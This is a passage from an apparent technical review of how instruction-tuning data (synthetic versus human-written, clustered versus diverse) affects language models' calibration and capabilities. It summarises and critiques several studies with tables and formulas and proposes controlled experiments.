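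Response length could affect calibration in either direction. If the responses in the two training sets were as long as those in the full datasets, Alpaca's contained about 0.7 million tokens and OpenAssistant's about 2.3 million. Since more training made calibration worse, the extra text might have been expected to worsen OpenAssistant's calibration. However, short responses are more often a bare label or name, so they more often train the model to put nearly all its probability on one token straight after the question, which is where MMLU measures confidence.

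Incorrect responses don't have a predictable effect on ECE either. Text-davinci-003 and the volunteers both made mistakes, but Zhu and colleagues did not check the accuracy of either training set. If a teacher makes the same mistake consistently, the student learns to make it with confidence, which raises ECE. Random mistakes lower the student's confidence. If one in ten answers to easy questions is wrong at random, the loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.9. Lower confidence could reduce the ECE of an overconfident model.

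Finally, the datasets differ in style. The personal tone that Zhu and colleagues noticed in OpenAssistant may make its wording harder to predict, and so keep confidence lower, even when the tasks are ordinary. OpenAssistant's guidelines also encouraged replies that warn users about the weaknesses of automated assistants, such as made-up facts. These warnings don't lower ECE by themselves, because the tests use token probabilities, not what a model writes about its own reliability.

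### Evidence that would separate the causes

Another study from the same period fits poorly with diversity as the main cause. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the fine-tuned models Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA 2 Chat were all more accurate but less well calibrated than their base models, and that the gap was especially large for Vicuna. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations from ShareGPT, which scores higher than Alpaca's data on every embedding-based measure in the earlier comparison. If diversity were the main cause, Vicuna should have been better calibrated than Alpaca. The result would make more sense if the main cause were the responses, since models wrote them for both datasets. But Vicuna was also trained on much longer conversations, so this comparison is confounded too.

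Zhu and colleagues did not vary diversity alone in any run, and two fairly simple experiments would have been more informative. They could have drawn two sets of 11,000 examples from Alpaca, one from a few dense groups and the other spread widely, with responses of similar length and quality. Since the teacher would also have been the same, a difference in ECE would have been good evidence about clustering. They could also have had text-davinci-003 answer OpenAssistant's prompts. If a model trained on those answers had been as badly calibrated as the one trained on Alpaca, the author of the responses would have mattered more than the instructions.

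In December 2023, Zhu and colleagues reported that one base model was less well calibrated after full fine-tuning on Alpaca than after full fine-tuning on the same number of pairs from OpenAssistant. This is best read as a historical result. A single pair of datasets can't establish a rule about synthetic and human-written data, and Zhu and colleagues mention no repeat runs with other random samples.

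Alpaca's poor results don't extend to every base model or to all synthetic data, judging by the later paper *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025). Of three datasets, Alpaca led to the highest ECE on MMLU for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but OpenHermes, which is also synthetic, led to the lowest for both. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, all three datasets gave almost the same ECE, between 0.341 and 0.353.

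## Why fine-tuning changes a model's confidence

Fine-tuned models are usually less well calibrated than their base models, even when the fine-tuning data is quite unlike Alpaca. To explain this, researchers have proposed that fine-tuning may make the features inside a model less varied, pass on a teacher model's confidence, let the model memorise repeated examples, or reward something other than accurate probabilities. A clustered dataset could contribute to some of these problems, but all of them can also arise with a diverse one.

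### Base models and tuned models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU. They tested the tuned versions with and without a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The figures are ECE:

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
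|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027, so the template accounts for about a sixth of the total. (These values include the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so they aren't comparable with ECE figures from other studies.)

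The template also affects how confident models are in an answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models how likely an answer was to be right, the models gave higher confidence if it appeared in the assistant's turn than if it appeared in the user's. The average gap was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked. It is hard to see how a lack of variety in the instructions would cause this.

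These tuned models had all gone through their developers' full post-training, which normally includes more than supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show which stage made calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also overstate the results of the Alpaca and OpenAssistant study when they cite it as evidence that synthetic data is a main driver of miscalibration.

Whether tuning looks harmful can depend on the measurement. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found that expected calibration error (ECE) fell after tuning in some cases, such as Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. But when they read the model's confidence from the option letters and counted the errors in every option's probability, every tuned model did worse than its base version on every task.

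In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning alone to train three base models on OpenHermes and on a Tülu 3 mixture, and tested them on a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.023 to about 0.07 with either dataset. Gemma 2 2B's rose from 0.051 to 0.185 with Tülu 3 and 0.317 with OpenHermes. In Yoruba, which the fine-tuning data did not include, the models became more confident without becoming more accurate.

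The researchers conclude that tuning worsens calibration in every language, but their averages on a harder test in 29 languages don't all show this. On that test, tuning lowered Mistral 7B's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.150 to about 0.13, an improvement, and raised its accuracy from 24% to 28% with OpenHermes and 31% with Tülu 3.

### Features that move together

In their earlier paper on label smoothing, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why fine-tuning might harm calibration. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its features, and predicts the next token from them. A theorem they borrow from earlier work limits the error on data unlike the training data:

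$$E_{\text{new}} \;\le\; E_{\text{train}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \varepsilon_N$$

Each $E$ is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and those of an ideally calibrated model. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\Delta$ is the error that remains on the two kinds of data even with the best single set of weights. The last term, $\varepsilon_N$, shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows.

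The important quantity is $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix after scaling each feature to a variance of 1. It measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. For two features with correlation $r$, $\sigma_{\min}$ is $1-|r|$, so $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is 2 when the features are uncorrelated, 20 at a correlation of 0.9, and 200 at 0.99. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as the features duplicate each other more.

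A weaker guarantee doesn't mean a larger error, though, and for a real language model the guarantee is too loose to limit the error. The squared difference between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, but for Gemma 2 2B the middle term is at least 2,304, because the model has 2,304 features and the smallest singular value can't exceed 1.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions:

- The model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature.
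- Each feature has the same distribution in the training data and the new data, and only the relationships between features change.
- Every pair of features follows a two-dimensional bell curve.

The first assumption doesn't hold for language models, because the softmax function that produces their probabilities mixes all the features. Huang and colleagues cite other research showing that fine-tuning makes features less varied, but they don't report singular values for their own models.

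Variety among features is also different from variety in a dataset, though the two may be linked. The covariance comes from the features of the training texts, so a narrow set of texts might make many features rise and fall together. But including every example 100 times would make the dataset far more repetitive without changing $\sigma_{\min}$. Fine-tuning can also change the features themselves, whatever the dataset. The theorem gives a reason to measure features before and after training on clustered data, but it is not evidence that clustering harms calibration.

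### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes what the model has to predict. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the next token $y$ and 0 for all the others. Label smoothing takes away a small share $\beta$ and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary $V$:

$$q_k = \begin{cases} 1-\beta+\beta/|V| & \text{if } k = y \\ \beta/|V| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad L = -\sum_{k} q_k \log p_k$$

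With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the right token a probability of about 0.9, and higher confidence raises it. This has much the same effect as training on data with random mistakes in one answer out of ten, except that the model never has to learn any particular wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on three datasets. In each cell, the ECE on MMLU without smoothing comes first, and the ECE with smoothing second:

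| Base model | Alpaca | Tülu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing hardly changed accuracy, so it mostly corrected the models' confidence. For Gemma, the choice of loss mattered much more than the data. Smoothing lowered its ECE by more than 0.2 on every dataset, which is more than any gap between datasets. The data mattered more for Llama, which was worse calibrated after training on Alpaca with smoothing than on either of the other datasets without it.

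Alpaca's poor results may come from a lack of variety, but the datasets also differ in other ways, including their size and their teachers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) puts Tülu 3's fine-tuning data at 940,000 examples, about 18 times as many as Alpaca's. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage, Llama was better calibrated with Tülu 3 than with OpenHermes (0.049 against 0.063), so even the ranking of the datasets isn't stable. All six published HellaSwag numbers for Gemma on Alpaca are identical to Mistral's, which looks like a copying error.

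Huang and colleagues argue that smoothing works partly by making features more varied. Smoothing also penalises high probabilities directly, which is a simpler explanation, and their results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Smoothing helped much less with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. They argue that a model with few features and a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability on one token as easily, so it has less overconfidence to correct.

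### A teacher's certainty

Model-written responses could make a student overconfident even if the instructions were perfectly diverse. Suppose a teacher assigns well-calibrated probabilities of 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no" for a certain kind of question. If its answers are drawn at random from these probabilities, 60% of the training answers are "yes", and a student learns a confidence of about 0.6. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of "yes" answers rises to 64%. If the teacher always gives its most likely answer, as text-davinci-002 did for the outputs in Unnatural Instructions, every training answer is "yes". The student then learns to answer "yes" with a confidence near 1 but is still right only 60% of the time.

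This is still a hypothesis for instruction data. The closest test is in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares student models trained on all of a teacher's probabilities with students trained only on its top choice. The top-choice students tended to be more confident than the teacher, though with the largest teachers they were underconfident in some ranges. These results only partly fit the example, and the experiment did not use different instruction datasets.

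He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, found that confidence learned on a trivial task can carry over to a hard one. They trained LLaMA 7B on multiple-choice questions where the task was to find a given English word among four options, then tested it on MMLU, which requires quite different knowledge. When they computed the loss only on the opening bracket of the answer, the model learned the format but not which option to pick, and its confidence and expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU stayed close to those of the base model prompted with worked examples. When they computed the loss on the option letter, the model became overconfident on MMLU.

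This makes it more plausible that Alpaca's short answers contributed to its model's overconfidence. But the effect doesn't depend on who wrote the answers, because people can also write short questions with only one right answer.

A student model may also copy a teacher's confidence without having the knowledge behind it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) studies a method in which the student writes an answer and a teacher with extra information, such as evidence not given to the student, supplies the target probability of each token. The student learns to sound as sure as the teacher without having that information. Something similar could happen when a small model is trained on a large model's confident answers about obscure facts, though in ordinary instruction tuning the student is trained only on the teacher's text, not its token probabilities.

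*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning makes models' predictions of text less spread out but also less accurate, with a stronger effect in larger models. The hypothesis implies less spread-out predictions, but the developers tuned the models using their own data and methods. The paper calls for more controlled tuning experiments.

Synthetic responses don't always raise confidence. The first stage in training the chatbot Zephyr was supervised fine-tuning of Mistral 7B on UltraChat's model-written conversations. He et al. found that this stage did not change Mistral's confidence on MMLU. The resulting model was the only tuned model in their study that stayed as well calibrated as its base model.

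### Repeated training on the same examples

If models memorise the responses they train on repeatedly, that would explain why ECE kept rising over three epochs in the Alpaca and OpenAssistant study. A clustered dataset might speed up memorisation, since training on near-copies is a little like training on one example several times.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) describes how confidence changed in six models over ten epochs of training on English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about passages in SQuAD, and maths problems from GSM8K. The models' average log-probability for their own outputs tended to rise with each epoch. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 53% of the test answers gained confidence from one epoch to the next, but only 8% both gained confidence and improved.

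The paper's headline result is that calibration got worse after fine-tuning in 112 of 216 configurations and better in 104. A configuration is a combination of one of the six models, one of the three tasks and one of 12 confidence scores. But "calibration" here does not mean a low ECE. The researchers used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality:

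$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{confidence}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Computing PRR involves discarding outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracking the average quality of the rest. $A$ is the area under the resulting curve. A PRR of 1 means confidence ranks the outputs perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance. If a model's confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.9 on every question, its PRR would not change, though its ECE might rise by 0.4.

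The nearly even split is also partly an artefact, because some of the 12 scores, such as average entropy, go up when the model is less certain, and the researchers did not reverse their signs. For BART, a small older model, average token probability became better at ranking translations, by 0.209. Average entropy, which carries almost the same information, appears to have become worse by 0.208. The total therefore includes one improvement and one decline. For average token probability alone, PRR improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in maths.

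A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of repetition. It fixed training at 2,500 steps and varied the number of examples from 100 to 2,000, so the smaller sets were repeated more often. The differences in PRR were statistically significant in only 13 of the 216 configurations. Repetition therefore seldom changed how well confidence ranked the outputs, but it could still have made the models more overconfident.

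### What the training objective rewards

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that cross-entropy, the usual loss in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, encourages good calibration. Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions with a confidence of 0.7 but gets only 60% of them right. Its average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. A well-trained model should already have made such an easy improvement.

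Their argument covers whole answers as well as single tokens. They ask a model the same question 50 times and have another model group the replies by meaning, so that "Lima" and "It's Lima" count as one answer. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Lima, the model's confidence in Lima is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most common answer is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if rescaling its confidence alone cannot lower the loss. The rest of their argument is less certain. They assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They also expect the rescaling to be easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Such a prediction is plausible when the question is the capital of Peru, but not when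 it requires a long calculation.

The results of more than 650 tests on maths and general knowledge questions mostly matched these predictions. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. They were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about maths. Their most common answer to GSM8K's problems was nearly always right, but many individual attempts ended in a different answer. Tuned models were often overconfident.

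Reinforcement learning gives a model no comparable incentive to keep its probabilities accurate. If "yes" is right for 60% of some group of questions and each right answer earns one point, a model that always says "yes" averages 0.6 points. A model that says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% averages 0.52. The reward therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another in each pair, also lacks the property of cross-entropy that the proof depends on.

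Comparisons between stages of training mostly support this. Nakkiran et al. tested three versions of Mistral 7B from Zephyr's development. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than the version that also had DPO. He et al. likewise saw confidence rise sharply during DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which Qwen3 4B was trained on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse.

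Supervised fine-tuning can also raise a model's confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* reports that the probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated at every stage of Zephyr and Tülu 3, including the supervised one. He and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B's confidence rose during both supervised fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm's data and the reinforcement learning that followed. Calibration can also vary within a single answer. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained on a teacher's reasoning had useful confidence while it was still working, but its finished answers were harder to tell apart by confidence, perhaps because they all followed the teacher's patterns.

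These results are consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on data like the training data. The Alpaca and OpenAssistant study tested its models on text quite unlike their training data, and the multilingual study tested languages that its training data lacked. The theory also concerns the loss on new text, whereas training lowers the loss on examples the model has already seen. After three epochs on 11,000 examples, these two losses can differ greatly.

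Diversity could still matter under this theory. A broader dataset would probably include more examples that resemble any given test, and a larger one would need less repetition. But if the theory is right, a narrow dataset that resembles the test should do better than a diverse one that doesn't.

### Mixing in synthetic data

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, varied the share of synthetic data in the training set from 0% to 50%. With 30% synthetic data, Pythia 6.9B's expected calibration error (ECE) on maths problems rose from 0.08 to 0.14. It rose to 0.21 after a second round with fresh synthetic data and to 0.28 after a third.

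Du and colleagues, however, used task-specific data rather than general instruction data. They first fine-tuned Pythia on ordinary training sets for five tasks, including GSM8K. The resulting model then wrote new examples for each task, and they trained it on a mixture of these and the originals, deliberately without filtering. Since the model solved only 24.1% of the test problems, many of its own solutions were probably wrong. Training on its own wrong solutions could make a model overconfident, however diverse the problems were.

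The result has other problems. The 0.08 comes from the model before its second round of training, so three more epochs may explain part of the increase. One table gives the accuracy with 30% synthetic data as 23.8% and another as 19.3%, and only the higher figure supports the paper's claim that calibration fails before accuracy does. The paper also describes Self-Instruct as about 10% synthetic, although GPT-3 wrote all but 175 of its instructions. The paper's advice that up to 20% synthetic data is safe therefore offers little guidance on self-instruct datasets.

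### An experiment that would isolate diversity

None of these studies changes the diversity of the instructions while holding everything else fixed. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports finding no earlier research on how the variety of words in a model's output relates to the model's calibration.

A suitable experiment could start with the human-written instructions that Ma and colleagues took from LMSYS-Chat-1M and a similar number of model-written ones. Researchers would draw two sets of 10,000 instructions from each pool, one from a few dense clusters and one from the whole range. The two clustered sets should have about the same diversity score, and so should the two broad ones. All four sets should also match in response length, accuracy and the share of one-word answers.

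One teacher would answer every instruction twice, once with its most likely response and once with a response sampled at a temperature of 1. That gives eight kinds of dataset. With five separate draws of each kind, the experiment would need 40 fine-tuning runs per base model, all with the same settings. Some extra runs would make one pass over 30,000 examples instead of three passes over 10,000, which removes the repetition but keeps the number of updates the same.

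The main explanations predict different results:

| Main cause | Where calibration should be worse |
|---|---|
| Clustered instructions | clustered sets, whoever wrote them and however the teacher answered |
| Model-written instructions | model-written sets, even at equal diversity |
| The teacher's certainty | sets with the teacher's most likely responses, even if the instructions are broad |
| Repetition | three passes over 10,000 examples, compared with one pass over 30,000 |
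| Mismatch with the test | tests unlike the training data, but not new examples from the same set |

The tests should therefore include new examples from each training set as well as MMLU and open questions with sampled answers. Researchers should report average confidence and accuracy alongside ECE. They could also compute the smallest singular value of the features on one fixed set of texts before and after each run, to check whether clustered data makes features less varied.

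The five draws need to use different groups of instructions, not just different random seeds. A clustered set of mostly poems might affect confidence on MMLU differently from a set of mostly multiple-choice questions. With only one clustered set, a researcher could mistake the effect of its subject for the effect of clustering.

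## The effect on capability

Researchers have studied instruction data's effect on a model's abilities far more often than its effect on calibration. A few of their experiments change only one property of the data. The results depend heavily on the test, especially on whether its tasks are new to the model and whether another model grades the answers.

### Early comparisons of human and synthetic data

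In *Self-Instruct*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 for two epochs on the tasks it had written. They tested it on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, giving it only a description of each task. ROUGE-L here compares the model's answer with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Instruction data | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | T0 data (research datasets with human-written instructions) | 37.9 |
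| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI's private data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | Super-NaturalInstructions, other tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

GPT-3's rise in ROUGE-L from 6.8 to 39.9 probably comes more from format than from new skills. Without tuning, its output was rambling and didn't stop when it should, which sharply lowers ROUGE-L even when the output contains the right answer. T5, a base model with a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 25.7 with no instruction tuning. The gains on these tasks also levelled off after a few hundred generated instructions.

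Self-Instruct's two-point lead over T0's data is too small to support much of a conclusion about human-written data, especially since the model trained on the human-written data most similar to the test scored about ten points higher than the one trained on Self-Instruct data.

The researchers also wrote 252 instructions based on everyday uses such as email and social media, and graded the models' answers themselves. The Self-Instruct model easily beat GPT-3 trained on either human-written research collection. Training it on more than 16,000 instructions improved it little. Having text-davinci-003 rewrite the outputs in the training data improved the result by about 10%, so better answers to the same instructions helped more than tripling the number of instructions did.

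*How Far Can Camels Go?*, a 2023 study with the same lead author, compared 12 datasets and two mixtures by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on each. The study also used the mixture of human and GPT data to train Tülu, a family of open models. The table shows some of the results. CoT contains human-written reasoning, and Flan V2 consists of research datasets with human-written instructions. AlpacaEval scores are win rates against text-davinci-003.

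| Training data | MMLU | School maths | Hard reasoning (BBH) | Questions in 11 languages | Code | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
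| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Human and GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

No dataset was best at everything. CoT nearly tripled the maths score. Flan V2 did best on MMLU but worst on AlpacaEval. The Self-Instruct data, which had greatly improved GPT-3, made LLaMA worse on all five benchmarks. Wang and colleagues blame the poor quality of GPT-3's output. LLaMA also had less to gain from learning the format, because three of the five benchmarks included worked examples in the prompt.

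The ranking of human and synthetic data depends on whether AlpacaEval is included. Over all six tests, GPT4-Alpaca averages 37.6 and Dolly 30.5. Without AlpacaEval, Dolly averages 33.9, ahead of OpenAssistant (32.6), GPT4-Alpaca (32.5) and Alpaca (30.4). LLaMA with no instruction tuning averages 33.6 on the same five tests.

Replacing Alpaca's responses with GPT-4's raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.9% to 63.1%, but the MMLU score by only 1.9 points.

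### Human and model-written instructions with the same teacher

The best test of who writes the instructions comes from Ma and colleagues, whose new responses to the human instructions in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from two models that also generated versions of Magpie. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of examples from each source and tested it on the 80 conversations of MT-Bench, which GPT-4 scores out of 10:

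| Teacher | Examples | Magpie's instructions | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Magpie), 405B (human) | 300,000 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

In the first two rows, where the teacher is the same, human instructions give scores that are 0.59 and 0.68 higher. When Ma and colleagues sampled answers from a model five times, its score typically varied by about 0.1, which doesn't include any variation from retraining the model. The third row is less informative because the human instructions also had the larger teacher.

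Ma and colleagues chose the human sets by having a model score the quality of each response and keeping the best. To match the smaller Magpie set, they kept the top 11% of their 453,055 examples. Their method follows Magpie's filter, but the two filters may not have been equally strict, so some of the gap may come from the selection. A random sample of the human examples would have been a cleaner comparison. With Gemma's responses, training on the best 200,000 examples gave a score of 6.50, while training on all 453,671 gave 6.40, so discarding more than half the data evidently did no harm.

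Human instructions may also have suited MT-Bench. The group that created the test also collected LMSYS-Chat-1M, and its users' questions may have partly shaped its view of what makes a good test question.

Replacing the responses mattered much more than replacing the instructions. With the original responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.10, or 4.15 when Gemma picked the best response wherever an instruction had several. With new responses from Llama 3.1 405B, it scored 6.82. That gain of about 2.7 points is roughly four times the advantage of human instructions over Magpie's. The old responses came from 25 models in 2023, including some from the GPT and Claude families, so the new ones were more uniform as well as better, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

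Ma and colleagues then compared their full datasets with the strongest version of Magpie on four student models:

| Student | Magpie | Human instructions, Llama's responses | Human instructions, Gemma's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

OLMo is the exception among the four students. When trained on Ma and colleagues' data with Llama's responses, it scored higher than when trained on Magpie on the first turn of each conversation (7.50 against 7.16) but much lower on the second (5.39 against 6.50). Ma and colleagues point out that this version of Magpie has multi-turn conversations, while their own data has only single exchanges. That can't be the whole explanation, because the other three students also trained on single exchanges and still beat their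 Magpie-trained versions on the second turn.

They also translated the instructions into Japanese and had the same two teachers answer them. All five students they tested did better with this data than with a Japanese self-instruct dataset written by GPT-4. This is weaker evidence about human instructions, since the self-instruct dataset was about a ninth of the size and had a different teacher. Oddly, Llama's responses trained the better student every time in English, but Gemma's did in Japanese.

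GPT-4 assigned all these scores by judging open-ended answers. Human instructions probably make a model better at chat, but the study has no English test with fixed answers, such as maths problems, to show whether the benefit extends beyond chat.

### Less varied questions about a television manual

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for customer support. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to answer questions about a Samsung television from passages in its manual. Llama 3 8B wrote the answers to 534 crowd-sourced training questions. For each synthetic set, either GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B wrote two question-answer pairs for each of 208 sections of the manual, 416 pairs in all. GPT-4o then corrected the answers in both synthetic sets and in one version of the crowd-sourced set.

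Llama's synthetic questions were less varied than the crowd-sourced ones. Pairs of Llama's questions had an average BERTScore similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for pairs of crowd-sourced questions. In Llama's questions, 41% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 54% in the crowd-sourced questions. However, the crowd-sourced questions were also shorter, which can affect both measures.

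FactScore is the share of a response's claims that the manual supports. For the other two columns, three linguistics students checked answers to 50 ordinary questions and 50 harder ones from online forums:

| Training questions | FactScore | Good answers (of 100) | Answers with invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.908 | 75 | 13 |
| crowd-sourced, answers corrected by hand | 0.881 | 69 | 14 |
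| crowd-sourced, answers corrected by GPT-4o | 0.897 | 70 | 13 |
| GPT-4o's | 0.912 | 78 | 9 |
| Llama's | 0.921 | 82 | 7 |
| Llama's, plus 100 unanswerable questions | 0.946 | 91 | 6 |

The difference between 70 and 82 good answers out of 100 is borderline statistically significant. Only the last model was significantly better than Llama without extra training, and its advantage came partly from learning when to refuse. To teach this, Lewis and colleagues paired 100 questions with the wrong passage and had Llama explain that the passage didn't contain the answer.

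The researchers suggest that the synthetic data worked better because it was closer to Llama's own language. To test this, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is more surprising to a model. They built two training sets, each half from GPT-4o and half from Llama, one with pairs that were relatively familiar to Llama and the other with more surprising pairs. Fine-tuning on the familiar set gave a FactScore of 0.910, compared with 0.883 for the surprising set, a significant difference.

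This supports familiarity as a cause, but it doesn't show that low diversity helps. In the synthetic sets, one model wrote each question together with its answer, which may have made both fit the passage better. The crowd-sourced data had no obvious advantage, despite having more questions and more variety. Nearly every test question required the same skill, which Llama already had, so a wider range of questions could teach it little.

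### Rules the model has never seen

Diversity matters much more when the test requires something new. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) studied this with string rewriting. The model receives a rule and a string of letters, and must apply the rule to the first match. Given the rule "aa → bac" and the string "caaba", it should write "cbacba". The rule is the instruction and the string is its input, so the experimenters can vary each separately.

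They trained small models with the GPT-2 design from scratch, always on a million examples, and tested them on rules that were not in the training data. Since the budget was fixed, more rules meant fewer examples of each:

$$\text{number of rules} \times \text{examples per rule} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new rules, even with more than 3,000 examples of each training rule. Models trained on at least 1,000 rules always did, and the change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

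The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. The researchers trained some models only on rules with a strict pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbb"), repeated sequences ("abcabc") or mirror images ("abccba"). A model trained on one of these patterns failed on rules with less strict patterns, no matter how many rules it had seen. Training on the first two patterns together didn't help, but training on all three did, as long as there were enough rules.

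Varied inputs also improved accuracy. In one test, the letters to be replaced could appear between one and 20 times in the string. A model trained on 1,000 rules with strings where the letters appeared only once was right 41% of the time. Training on a mixture of one, five, 10, 15 and 20 appearances raised accuracy to 94%. With 500 rules, the mixture gave 62% accuracy, while training on a single count gave at most 7%. Neither approach worked with 200 rules.

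Zhang and colleagues gave some rules far more examples than others, much as a self-instruct dataset might have thousands of requests for poems and one about tax law. With 1,000 rules, a very uneven spread sharply reduced accuracy, because many rules became so rare that the model was in effect learning from fewer than 500. With 10,000 rules or more, a very uneven spread did little harm. A large synthetic dataset with dense clusters may therefore be diverse enough if it contains many rarer tasks.

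The threshold of 400 applies only to these models and this task. Whether each rule is a separate task is also debatable. All the rules require the same operation, so they could equally be called examples of a single task, in which case the lesson is only that a model needs varied examples to learn a general procedure.

A test on Llama 2 7B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, gave the same result. The model had to replace a word in a sentence with another word, encrypted by shifting each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. After training on few different instructions, it could handle only sentences where the word to be replaced did not appear, so that it just had to copy the sentence. With more instructions, it learned the full task. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), a shorter version of the same work,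 adds that with 9,000 instructions, halving the data evenly did no harm, but halving it unevenly did.

### Trading quality for diversity

With real instructions, choosing for diversity can mean accepting worse examples. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, proposed QDIT to control this trade-off. The full method weighs quality as well as facility location, and at each step adds the example $a$ with the highest score:

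$$f(a \mid A, \alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,d(a \mid A) + \alpha\, q(a)$$

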